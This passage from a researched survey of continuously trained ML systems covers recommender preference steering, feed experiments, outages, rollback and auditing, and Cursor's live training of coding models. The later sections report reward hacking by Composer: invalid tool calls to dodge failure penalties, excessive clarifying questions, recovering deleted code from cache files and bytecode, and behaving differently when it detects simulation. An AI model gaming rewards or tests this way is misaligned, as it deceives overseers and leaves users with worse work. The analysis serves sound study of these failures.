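Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. At each step, users choose from a selection of items and shift their preferences toward ones they expect the service to satisfy more easily. This rule is adapted from an economic theory. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are in either of two regions of the circle, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues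 compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning on engagement over time.

They graded each item a person chose against that person's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. The random recommender stands in for how tastes might drift without steering. The penalized version in the table was trained on all three grades, weighted equally.

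| Training goal | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Counting later engagement in the recommender's training raised engagement by 31%, but judged by users' initial preferences, the items it chose were worthless on average. The recommender trained on immediate engagement shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Training only on the next click therefore removes the reward for changing users, but the recommender can still change them.

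A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what the simulated users saw and chose. The policies ranked the same when scored with the inferred preferences, but the unpenalized long-run policy received a total of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. A company relying on such a model could pick the better policy but still underestimate the harm.

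The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to another proposal, which would reward a recommender according to an earlier model of the user's tastes. Someone who takes up an interest in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than add one to keep them the same, since good arguments and new evidence should be able to change minds.

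All three simulations, like the earlier ones of feedback loops, depend on the researchers' rules for how users respond. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would respond to the incentive to change users, and that this may not happen in real settings. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of users' preferences occurs in practice.

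### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can test whether feeds change people. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. They found that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. The users also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on the users' political attitudes or polarization. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts or content from like-minded sources and didn't change political attitudes either.

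However, turning a ranking algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning it on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had used the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one.

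Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of their views on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their partisanship and hostility toward the other party (affective polarization) didn't measurably change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

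Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed, and the ranked feed showed far fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even after a return to chronological order, so a test that only switches the algorithm off would not detect the effect. The two groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, since people had chosen their original feed.

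The feed changed who its users follow, which outlasts a single session, and they became more engaged. This comes close to one part of Russell's argument, but the experiment doesn't show that the opinion change caused the extra engagement, or that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because changing users' opinions would increase engagement later. These posts may simply have attracted more immediate reactions, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the results also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The experiment also found no effect on polarization, which fits poorly with the idea that the feed made people more predictable by making them more extreme.

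Changing the order of posts can affect hostility between parties, though. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 10-day experiment with 1,256 participants on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, and the researchers' software moved them up or down the feed. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw more of these posts felt on average about 2 points colder toward the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer, according to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel, but it doesn't show what X's own training led its feed to do.

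On YouTube, the recommender seems to have pulled heavy viewers of partisan videos toward the center. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used bots to compare what people watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from a large US panel, 93 of them from people who watched far-right news. In each run, four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations. Across 1,304 runs, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. The videos also didn't become more extreme as a run went on.

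In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots with longer far-right histories. This is evidence against the idea that the recommender keeps viewers on extreme videos or leads them to more extreme ones, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. But bots have no opinions, so the experiment could not test whether recommendations change what viewers believe. The people whose histories the bots copied may also have used YouTube for years, so what Hosseinmardi and colleagues count as a viewer's own preference could include the effects of earlier recommendations.

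The field evidence supports the claim that feeds can change some opinions by small amounts over days or weeks. Even a small push on each person could matter on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The incentive to steer people does appear in the models, but none of these experiments varied how the recommender was trained, so they don't establish that a deployed recommender steers people because its training rewards it for doing so. A ranking model trained once and then frozen might have had the same effects as a continuously updated one. X's chronological feed also differs from its ranked feed in the accounts it draws on, as well as in its order.

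To isolate the cause, a platform would have to run several copies of its recommender, each serving its own group of users and training only on that group's behavior. One copy could train on the next click and another on clicks over the following month, with frozen versions of both for comparison. After some months, engineers could apply the same separate model to every group to measure whose clicks had become easier to predict. Outsiders can reorder a feed in the browser, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but only the platform can change what its recommender trains on.

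## What has broken in these systems, and how are bad updates caught?

When a continuously trained model gives bad results, the fault usually lies in the software and data around it. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous training pipelines, using almost 15 years of experience with such systems. They classified the outages by whether machine learning was at fault and by whether the cause lay in running a distributed system, which spreads its work over many computers. Their Google colleague Mary McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". An outage could belong to both groups, so between 30% and 60% belonged to neither. The usual causes McGlohon lists are common problems on large websites, such as software that engineers rolled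 out without proper checks, overloaded servers, and systems that interacted in unexpected ways.

The figures come from postmortems, reports that engineers write after someone has noticed a problem, decided that it counts as an incident and looked for the cause. A recommender that slowly narrowed its users' choices over a year, as some of the simulated ones did, would probably never lead to one. The 30% is therefore a share of the recorded outages in one pipeline at one company, and machine learning's share of the harm could be very different.

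Even a sudden problem can be hard to recognize. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, describes an online yarn shop where customers have complained for days about "weird" search results and revenue has dropped. The support and finance departments report the problem, but no automatic alarm has gone off. An engineer finds that the model has trained on new data and is running without errors, then compares 100,000 customer queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. The results look odd because warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of it has almost nothing in stock. Underwood based the story on a real outage, with the details changed, in which both the cause and the timeline were unclear. He concludes that many incidents are "detected first in public" because model quality is so hard to monitor.

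### A broken feed that the model learns from

If an input to a frozen model breaks, the predictions are bad until someone repairs the input. A continuously trained model also learns from the broken input, so the repair can cause a second failure.

A simple model like Google's from 2013 adds up contributions from its inputs to predict the log odds of a click. Suppose an ad has a true click rate of 2%, so the correct log odds are −3.89. One input, the ad's recent click rate, contributes +2.00, and the others together contribute −5.89. At noon the feed for the recent click rate fails and starts sending zeros. The log odds drop to −5.89 and the predicted click rate drops to 0.28%. When the ad still appears, users click on it 2% of the time, so the model's predictions are too low and each round of training raises the other weights a little. By evening they have risen enough to bring the prediction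 back to 2%.

When an engineer repairs the feed, the recent click rate again adds 2.00 to the log odds. They rise to −1.89, and the model predicts a click rate of 13%. The service now overvalues the ad more than sixfold, and will do so until training reverses the afternoon's changes.

One broken feed can affect many models at once. McMahan and colleagues describe hundreds of active models at Google that drew on thousands of input signals, often built by other teams. McGlohon adds that some training pipelines depend on each other.

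A failure can also stop training without corrupting anything. The service then keeps using its last good weights, and everything seems to work while they go stale. If training stops for six hours and the machines can process data 1.25 times as fast as it arrives, they gain only 15 minutes on the backlog every hour after the restart, so they need another 24 hours to catch up. At twice the speed of arrival, they would need six. A model that trains in time order processes the oldest events first, so its weights lag until it catches up, and even a few hours' lag can hurt an ad model, as Meta found. Buying only enough machines for normal traffic saves money but slows recovery. McGlohon recommends keeping spare capacity for recovery, deciding in advance which jobs go first, and letting an overloaded stage slow down the stages that feed it.

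### When training diverges

Training can ruin a model even if all its inputs are sound. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem, called loss divergence, in a model that ranks videos at YouTube. In one training run, the model was healthy at step 198,700, slightly worse 100 steps later, and no better than guessing by step 198,900, when its AUC had fallen to 0.5. If each step used about 65,000 examples, as in the paper's main experiments, the model lost what it had learned from nearly 13 billion examples while training on 13 million more.

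Tang and colleagues attribute divergence to taking steps that are too large where the loss curves steeply. A model with a single weight w shows how this works. Let the loss be αw²/2, which is lowest at w = 0 and curves more steeply the larger α is. The gradient is αw, so a step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w − ηαw = (1 − ηα)w

The weight approaches 0 only if the factor 1 − ηα lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η < 2/α. With α = 20, the limit is 0.1. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far from the minimum as at the start. In a neural network the curvature differs by direction and changes during training, but the limit still mostly holds if α is the largest curvature in any direction.

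Continuous training makes it harder to stay below the limit. The model needs a high learning rate to keep up with new data, and Tang and colleagues think that a sudden change in the data can increase the curvature of the loss. YouTube's model also predicts several outcomes for each video, using some shared layers. If one prediction goes badly wrong, it produces large gradients that disturb the shared layers and make the other predictions go wrong too. After the failed run collapsed, the gradients in the top shared layer were too small for further training to repair the model.

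In a milder form, the loss jumps and then recovers. This usually does no lasting harm, and engineers can easily miss it because evaluating a model often enough to catch every jump would slow training down.

YouTube's engineers tried raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and drawing each batch from a longer period of data. Both helped until the model became more complex. Gradient clipping, a standard protection, shrinks a layer's gradient when its overall length is too great, but a problem in only a few weights may barely change that length. In a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights whose gradients all have size 1, increasing one gradient a thousandfold increases the length by only 3%.

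Tang and colleagues therefore designed Clippy, which checks every weight separately. With the settings in their tests, no weight may change in one step by more than half its current size plus 0.01. For a weight of 0.2 the limit is 0.11, so if the proposed change is 1.1, Clippy cuts the step for the whole layer to a tenth. Without any protection, even the smallest test model diverged. On the most complex model, Clippy allowed twice the learning rate that was possible with ordinary clipping. It also raised AUC from 72.27 to 72.37 on a scale of 0 to 100, which YouTube considers a very significant gain. The company now uses Clippy in some of its large production models. However, Clippy only limits the size of a step and does not detect bad data.

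### Two copies that disagree

A model can also be unreliable without looking broken. At Google, Anil and colleagues trained two copies of an ad model with the same design, settings and data, and compared their predictions for each ad. They divided the difference by the average of the two predictions, so 1.8% and 2.2% differ by 20%. For deep models, the average difference across ads can be that high. It comes from random starting weights, the varying order in which thousands of parallel computations finish, and small rounding errors.

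The two copies can have the same average accuracy, so validation may not reveal that their predictions differ. Anil and colleagues give the example of a model that has mostly seen good ads at the top of the page and attributes their clicks to position. The other copy happened to train first on a few good ads from lower down, and learned that relevance matters more. Both predict the same click rate for the ads in the log. Once deployed, the copy that relies on position shows fewer ads because it undervalues those lower on the page. The ads each copy selects become its later training data, so their predictions diverge further.

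An experimental model's good result may therefore come from a lucky training run, and the gain can vanish when engineers retrain the model for release. Google reduced the difference between copies from 17% to less than 10% by replacing a sharp-cornered function inside the network with a smoother one, which also raised accuracy by 0.1%. Averaging three copies of the network had only reduced the difference to 12%.

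### Clicks from people who aren't interested

Some bad training data is deliberate. A seller may try to raise a product's ranking, or lower a rival's, with clicks that reflect no real interest. The training program treats these clicks as ordinary positive examples.

False clicks have the most effect on items with little history. Suppose an ad has 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, a rate of 5%. Another 50 showings that all end in false clicks would raise the rate to 9.5%. For an ad with the same rate and a million showings, they would barely change it. The fast learning that helps a service judge new items therefore also makes those items easier to manipulate.

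Filters for false clicks work better when they have more time, because a pattern across many accounts may become clear only after hours. Even if the system then corrects the labels and trains on those events again, as Google's can, the false clicks have already affected some rankings. Live quality metrics may not reveal the problem, since a false click counts as a success until someone identifies it.

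### Why restoring old weights is not enough

Engineers can often end an ordinary software outage by restoring the previous version, but this may not fix a continuously trained model. If they restore this morning's weights, the model resumes training from this morning's place in the log. If the log still contains the broken inputs or false clicks, the model learns the same errors again. Engineers have to find the bad events first, then correct or skip them. Skipping a whole afternoon is quicker than sorting through it, but the model then also misses what it could have learned from the good events, including everything about videos posted that afternoon.

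Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo how users changed while the faulty model was running. Some followed accounts it recommended, some bought things, and some closed the app. The restored model takes their new histories as inputs and trains on their next clicks.

Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article about running machine learning models in production, points out that behavior depends on the serving program, the model and the data together, which makes it hard to decide what to revert and how. Training a new large model to fix the problem can take months and cost millions of dollars. Changing a language model's standing instructions or redoing part of its fine-tuning can still take days or weeks with proper tests.

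Restoring old weights can also discard recent learning. A company that saves a full copy once a day, as ByteDance does, could lose most of a day's learning, though a copy of recent changes can reduce the loss.

### The checks before an update reaches everyone

Data checks come first because they can stop a bad example before the model trains on it. McGlohon recommends checking the input data for anomalies, for instance with simple rules. If an input is normally blank in 2% of events and is suddenly blank in 60%, the system can stop training and alert an engineer. Google's 2013 system also checked configurations before training began and had automatic alerts for the signals that new and active models used. McGlohon recommends testing new software and settings in a separate staging environment.

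It is hard to decide how unusual the data can look before training should stop, because a holiday, a big news story and a broken feed can all change the numbers within an hour. A strict rule will sometimes stop training just when fresh weights would be most useful.

The next check is progressive validation, which scores the model on each event before training on it. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to make a prediction to compute the gradient anyway. Google added up the scores every hour. McMahan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the raw values, because some data is harder to predict. Even a model that predicts the exact click probability has an average logistic loss of 0.69 if the click rate is 50%, and only 0.098 if it is 2%. The loss can therefore rise or fall during the day just because the mix of countries and queries changes, so Google's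 engineers compared each model with a baseline model on the same events.

By the time an hourly score looks bad, the training copy has already learned from that hour's data. The check protects users only if the service waits for the score before using the new weights. The check can also stop detecting a problem that persists. In the broken-feed example, the model's average prediction was back at 2% by evening, so a check on the average alone would then have raised no alarm until the repair.

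An overall score can also hide a failure in part of the traffic. If an update improves the loss by 0.5% for 95% of the traffic and makes it 5% worse for the rest, the total still improves by about 0.2%, assuming both groups start with the same loss. McMahan and colleagues therefore broke their metrics down by country, query topic and page layout, and built a tool that shows the results in a grid of colored cells. There are hundreds of useful ways to divide the data, but checking so many groups produces false alarms. If each of 500 groups has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm by accident, engineers would get about five false alarms at every check.

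All of these tests use events that an earlier version helped to select. To find out how people react to a new version's own choices, a company has to show those choices to some of its users. In a process called canarying, engineers send a small share of the traffic to the new version, watch it closely, and gradually increase the share. This stage can catch failures that earlier ones miss, such as the instability that Twitter saw only in live training.

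Canarying works much better for a new design than for a single update. Suppose an update lowers the click rate from 5% to 4.95%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this needs roughly three million showings in each group. A service with a billion showings a day that uses the new version for 1% of them collects that many in about seven hours. If it updates every ten minutes, it will have produced 43 newer versions by then. With the same 1% share, a service with a million showings a day would need ten months. Murphy and Underwood similarly object that model behavior depends so much on users and time that a convincing test can delay the rollout. They add that several models are often live at once and can influence each other, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

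Many companies do far less than this. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of respondents said they did not monitor how their models performed in production.

### How Tencent's Ekko reverses an update

Ekko delivers updates faster by skipping the offline test. Sima and colleagues explain that a conventional system saves a checkpoint, tests it and then sends it to all data centers. For a model of several terabytes, saving and testing can take tens of minutes, and sending takes about a dozen more. Ekko sends each change directly. In production, on 4,600 servers in six data centers, updates reached every data center in 2.4 seconds on average. More than a billion people a day use services that run on Ekko.

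In a 15-day test on a short-video service, the engineers compared a ranking model trained on current data with one trained on data that was 20 minutes old. Users of the fresher model spent 1.68% more time browsing, and videos less than an hour old made up a 3.82% larger proportion of their recommendations. Delaying every update by 20 minutes for a safety check would presumably lose gains of about this size. Sima and colleagues also acknowledge that an update computed from seconds or minutes of data can contain enough noise to make the model worse.

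To catch such updates, Ekko keeps a second version of each model that trains on data usually several minutes older. This delayed model serves less than 1% of users. If the main model starts to do worse than the delayed one, a recent update is the likely cause. Software called the state manager tracks metrics from servers and users' devices and rates the main model as healthy, corrupted or uncertain. It declares a model corrupted only after monitoring it long enough to establish this with confidence. It then switches users to a healthy alternative model and begins a rollback.

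The rollback relies on a few "witness" servers. They receive every update like the other servers, but hold the newest ones in a log and apply them only after the state manager classifies the model as healthy, so they always have a recent good copy. After a failure, Ekko stops training the model and compares this copy with the corrupted weights. It writes back only the values that differ, labeled as newer than the corrupted ones so that other servers accept them. The restored parts must all date from nearly the same time, or they might not work together. A small amount of traffic then goes to the restored model, and training resumes once the metrics are back to normal.

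In a test, Ekko took 6.4 seconds to return a model to its state one minute earlier. Reloading a full checkpoint took 1,157 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Most of that was copying time, since each witness server held 113 GB and moving that much data over its 800-megabit-per-second connection would take about 1,130 seconds. Ekko is faster because few weights change in a short time. In Tencent's production services, about 3% change in an hour.

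The 6.4 seconds start when an engineer or program orders the rollback. They exclude the time needed to collect metrics and the wait for the servers to agree on the restored values. A bad update can reach everyone in 2.4 seconds, so how long users are exposed to it depends mainly on how quickly the state manager confirms a problem. Sima and colleagues give no figure for that. Because the test used a rollback on command, it is good evidence that Ekko can restore weights quickly, but little evidence of how many harmful updates it detects.

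A delayed model is also a poor reference for detecting slow harm. If quality falls by 1% over a week, two models whose training data is ten minutes apart differ in quality by about 0.001%, which is too little to notice. A week-old reference would show the decline more clearly, but it would have no embeddings for the week's new videos, so it might do worse than the main model even if the main model had deteriorated.

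### Monday's test and Tuesday's weights

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test cases on a model on Monday and finds no failures. If the cases are typical of real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a service that updates every ten minutes will have replaced the model's weights 144 times by the same time on Tuesday, and the result applies to the new weights only if the updates changed nothing important.

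Testing each version only against the one before it can miss gradual changes. If every update makes some undesirable output 0.1% more common, each comparison will look fine, but after 144 updates the output will be about 15% more common. To catch this, the company needs to compare new versions with something fixed, such as an older checkpoint or a set of requirements. A fixed standard works well for a rule like "never recommend this banned product", but less well for click prediction, because the right predictions change over time.

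An update can also change a model's individual outputs without changing its average score. Google's twin models had the same average accuracy but disagreed about individual ads, and Tuesday's model could differ from Monday's in the same way. Comparing individual outputs would reveal such changes, though some of them are improvements. In Murphy and Underwood's example, a test asks how many legs humans have and expects the answer "two". A more careful model might add that some people have one leg or none, and an automatic check would flag that answer as a deviation.

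A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, has time to test every checkpoint before deployment. When updates come every ten minutes or less, an auditor may learn more by examining the update process itself. The auditor would check which data the system accepts, how far one step can move the weights, and what triggers a rollback. The auditor could also feed a deliberately harmful update to an isolated copy of the system and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm, a figure missing from the Ekko paper. Approving the process also covers future versions of the model, but only for the kinds of failure that the process's checks can detect.

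People outside the company can observe little of this. Murphy and Underwood write that nothing guarantees that "GPT-4o" is the same system at 16:18 and 18:16. The provider may have installed a newly trained model, edited the standing instructions or added a safety filter, all under the same name. An outsider can send the same questions every day and record the answers, but a language model's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, and the record wouldn't show what caused a change. With a recommender, an outsider can't even repeat the question exactly, because each visit adds to the account's history. A provider could attach an identifier for the exact weights and instructions to every answer, and keep old versions for auditors to rerun. Otherwise, customers have to rely on the provider's explanation.

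Anthropic gave such an explanation after users complained that its Claude models had gotten worse. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's postmortem, in which Anthropic blames "infrastructure bugs alone" and denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Claude runs on three kinds of chips, each needing its own optimizations. The users were right that something had changed, but they could not have determined from Claude's answers whether the weights had changed.

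## Which language models have been updated from live user behavior?

The best-documented cases are two models in the code editor Cursor. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor's engineers updated the weights of both several times a day based on what users did with the output. Meta and GitHub have also used user reactions, but only to train or choose models whose weights then stay fixed. As with the ranking models, almost everything known about these systems comes from the companies that built them.

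### Teaching Tab when to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain. Often nobody could predict the programmer's next action, and a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer.

The simplest way to avoid showing bad suggestions is to filter them out. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used logistic regression to score each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it as a policy. In a simplified version of the reward, Tab receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so the expected reward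 for making a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab could jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

Tab learns from this reward by a policy gradient method. The model acts partly at random, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. Let s be the state of the user's code, a the action (a particular suggestion, or none), π(a | s, θ) the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action, and R(s, a) the reward. The direction that raises the average reward J is

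∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight, and E means an average over the situations users bring and the actions the model takes in them. For each action, the training program calculates which changes to the weights would make that action more likely, multiplies them by the reward, and then averages the results over all the actions.

A model with a single decision is enough to see the effect. Suppose it shows a certain suggestion with probability q, users accept that suggestion with probability p, and training can adjust only the log odds of showing it. The average gradient is then

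q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

When the model makes a suggestion half the time (q = 0.5), the gradient is +0.0375 if users would accept it 40% of the time and −0.0375 if they would accept it 10% of the time. Training therefore makes the popular suggestion more common and the unpopular one rarer. But when q has fallen to 1%, the gradient is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, because the model rarely makes the suggestion and users rarely get to judge it. If programmers would now accept it more often, the model will be slow to learn this. An ad ranker that has stopped showing an ad has the same problem.

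The formula holds only for on-policy data. Suppose an update lowers q from 50% to 20%, and the program then reuses the old data, in which the model made the suggestion half the time. It calculates a step of 0.5 × 0.8 × (p − 0.25) when the correct step is 0.2 × 0.8 × (p − 0.25), which is 2.5 times the correct size. With many possible suggestions, the step can also go in the wrong direction. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting old data, much as Google reweights non-clicks, but some of the weights become very large once the old and new versions of the model differ a lot.

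Cursor collects new data instead. At its September 2025 rate, it received 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Jain doesn't give the original accept rate. If it was 30%, users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the previous model and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and users would accept 303 and reject 487.

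By these numbers, programmers accepted the same number of suggestions and saw 30% fewer unwanted ones. That is a real improvement for anyone who writes code all day, and it is what the training rewarded, but it is weak evidence that Tab became better at writing code. Jain also doesn't say how Cursor compared the two models, or whether they differed in anything besides the live training.

An outside team tried to reproduce the method a month later. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team modified an open-source coding plugin to report whether the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users, so it had another language model grade each suggestion from 0 to 10 instead. After training on 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter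 model from the same family. The experiment shows that this kind of training can raise a score quickly when each request gets only one answer and one grade. But the team used the same kind of automatic grade for training and testing, so the small model may partly have learned to produce what the grader scores highly. The experiment didn't test whether programmers preferred the result.

### A new Composer every five hours

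Composer does much more per request than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor first trains it on programming tasks in a simulated computer environment. Cursor also trains it on real use, mainly because software can imitate a user's computer well but the user is harder to imitate (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026).

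Suppose a user asks Composer to add a login page, keeps most of the new code, and then types "that broke the menu". The editor logs these reactions, and Cursor's servers turn them into reward signals. They do the same for other users' sessions with the same checkpoint, which total billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The training program then calculates how to adjust all the weights. Engineers run the new checkpoint through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user. The cycle takes about five hours, so users could get four or five versions of Composer a day.

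Jackson and colleagues want the data to be fully or almost fully on-policy. They write that even then, the signal is noisy enough that each step needs a large batch. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it stops helping.

*How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital interview from the spring of 2026, gives more detail about moving the weights. The guests are Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and Dzhulgakov says a full copy takes up about a terabyte. In simulated training, a new copy is ready every five to fifteen minutes. Many of the stored numbers don't change in one step, so the engineers send only the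 differences, which can be about a twentieth the size of the full model. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the receiving servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology. ByteDance and Tencent also save time by sending only what has changed.

Jackson and colleagues report three results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests:

| What Cursor measured | Change |
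|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The figures come without the number of participants, the length of the tests or any estimate of uncertainty. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 82% stayed afterward. The first two measures also resemble the reward, which is partly based on the model's edits, and training usually improves whatever it rewards. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs found in the code a month later, would be more convincing. The drop in latency is harder to interpret because new weights in the same network don't make each token faster to produce. The model may have taken fewer steps or written shorter answers, or something else may have changed at the same time.

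The live loop is also only a small part of how Cursor trains Composer. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the loop can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't supply feedback. He also called it inefficient, because each step has to be very large and chips sit idle while the next batch of on-policy data comes in.

Dzhulgakov described live training as a useful extra. He pointed out that a simulated task can be tried 16 or 128 times, while a real user's request gets one attempt. If 4 of 16 simulated attempts succeed, the task is hard for the model, and training can reinforce whatever those four did differently. If the single attempt at a user's request fails, the program can't easily distinguish a poor attempt from a hard task, and the user has had to put up with the failure.

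### Two ways around the reward

Composer's training twice rewarded behavior that Cursor didn't want. One case involved tool calls, which an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so training made Composer more likely to issue one on tasks it would probably fail.

The reward explains these calls without assuming that the model intended them, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at some task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0, which is better, because the example never reaches the training program. Tab's reward deliberately gives 0 for showing nothing, so that the model stays silent when it would probably be wrong. Discarding examples accidentally gave Composer a similar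 way to avoid the penalty for failure. The engineers removed it by counting broken calls as failures. They don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so when an edit was risky, asking the user a clarifying question was safer than making the edit. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. A better reward would have stopped favoring questions once they became a nuisance, but Cursor's kept favoring them because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't describe. They noticed that Composer was editing code less often and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, which they write would otherwise have fallen steeply.

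### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

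That last sentence is true, but it assumes the thing in doubt. Users can stop a hack only if they notice the fault and the reward records their reaction. In both of Cursor's examples, the fault was easy to notice, since users can see when a task fails or an agent keeps asking questions. But the reward didn't record the problem properly, and the behavior spread until engineers changed the reward.

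Users can't react to faults they don't see. Suppose a program crashes when a customer's address is missing, and a user asks Composer to fix it. Composer could handle the missing address properly, or it could hide the error message and silently drop the order. Either edit stops the crash, so the user moves on, and the edit may stay in the code for months. If the fix that hides the error seems to work more often on the first try, training on the next hour's reactions will favor it, because users will discover the lost orders too late to affect those reactions.

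Part of Cursor's argument is sound, because some cheating is possible only in simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which software removes a feature from a working program and the model has to write it again. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. When a real user asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original to recover, so training on real requests rules out this shortcut. Cassano also says that Composer sometimes detects a simulated environment and behaves differently there, which can't happen if the environment is real.

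Cursor's engineers used monitoring tools to find the hacks in the simulated tasks, much as they had found the excess of clarifying questions. The published examples are only the ones they caught, so a hack that pleased users without changing the monitored numbers wouldn't be among them.

### Hearts for Meta AI

Meta tried a slower method on its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a response. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart.

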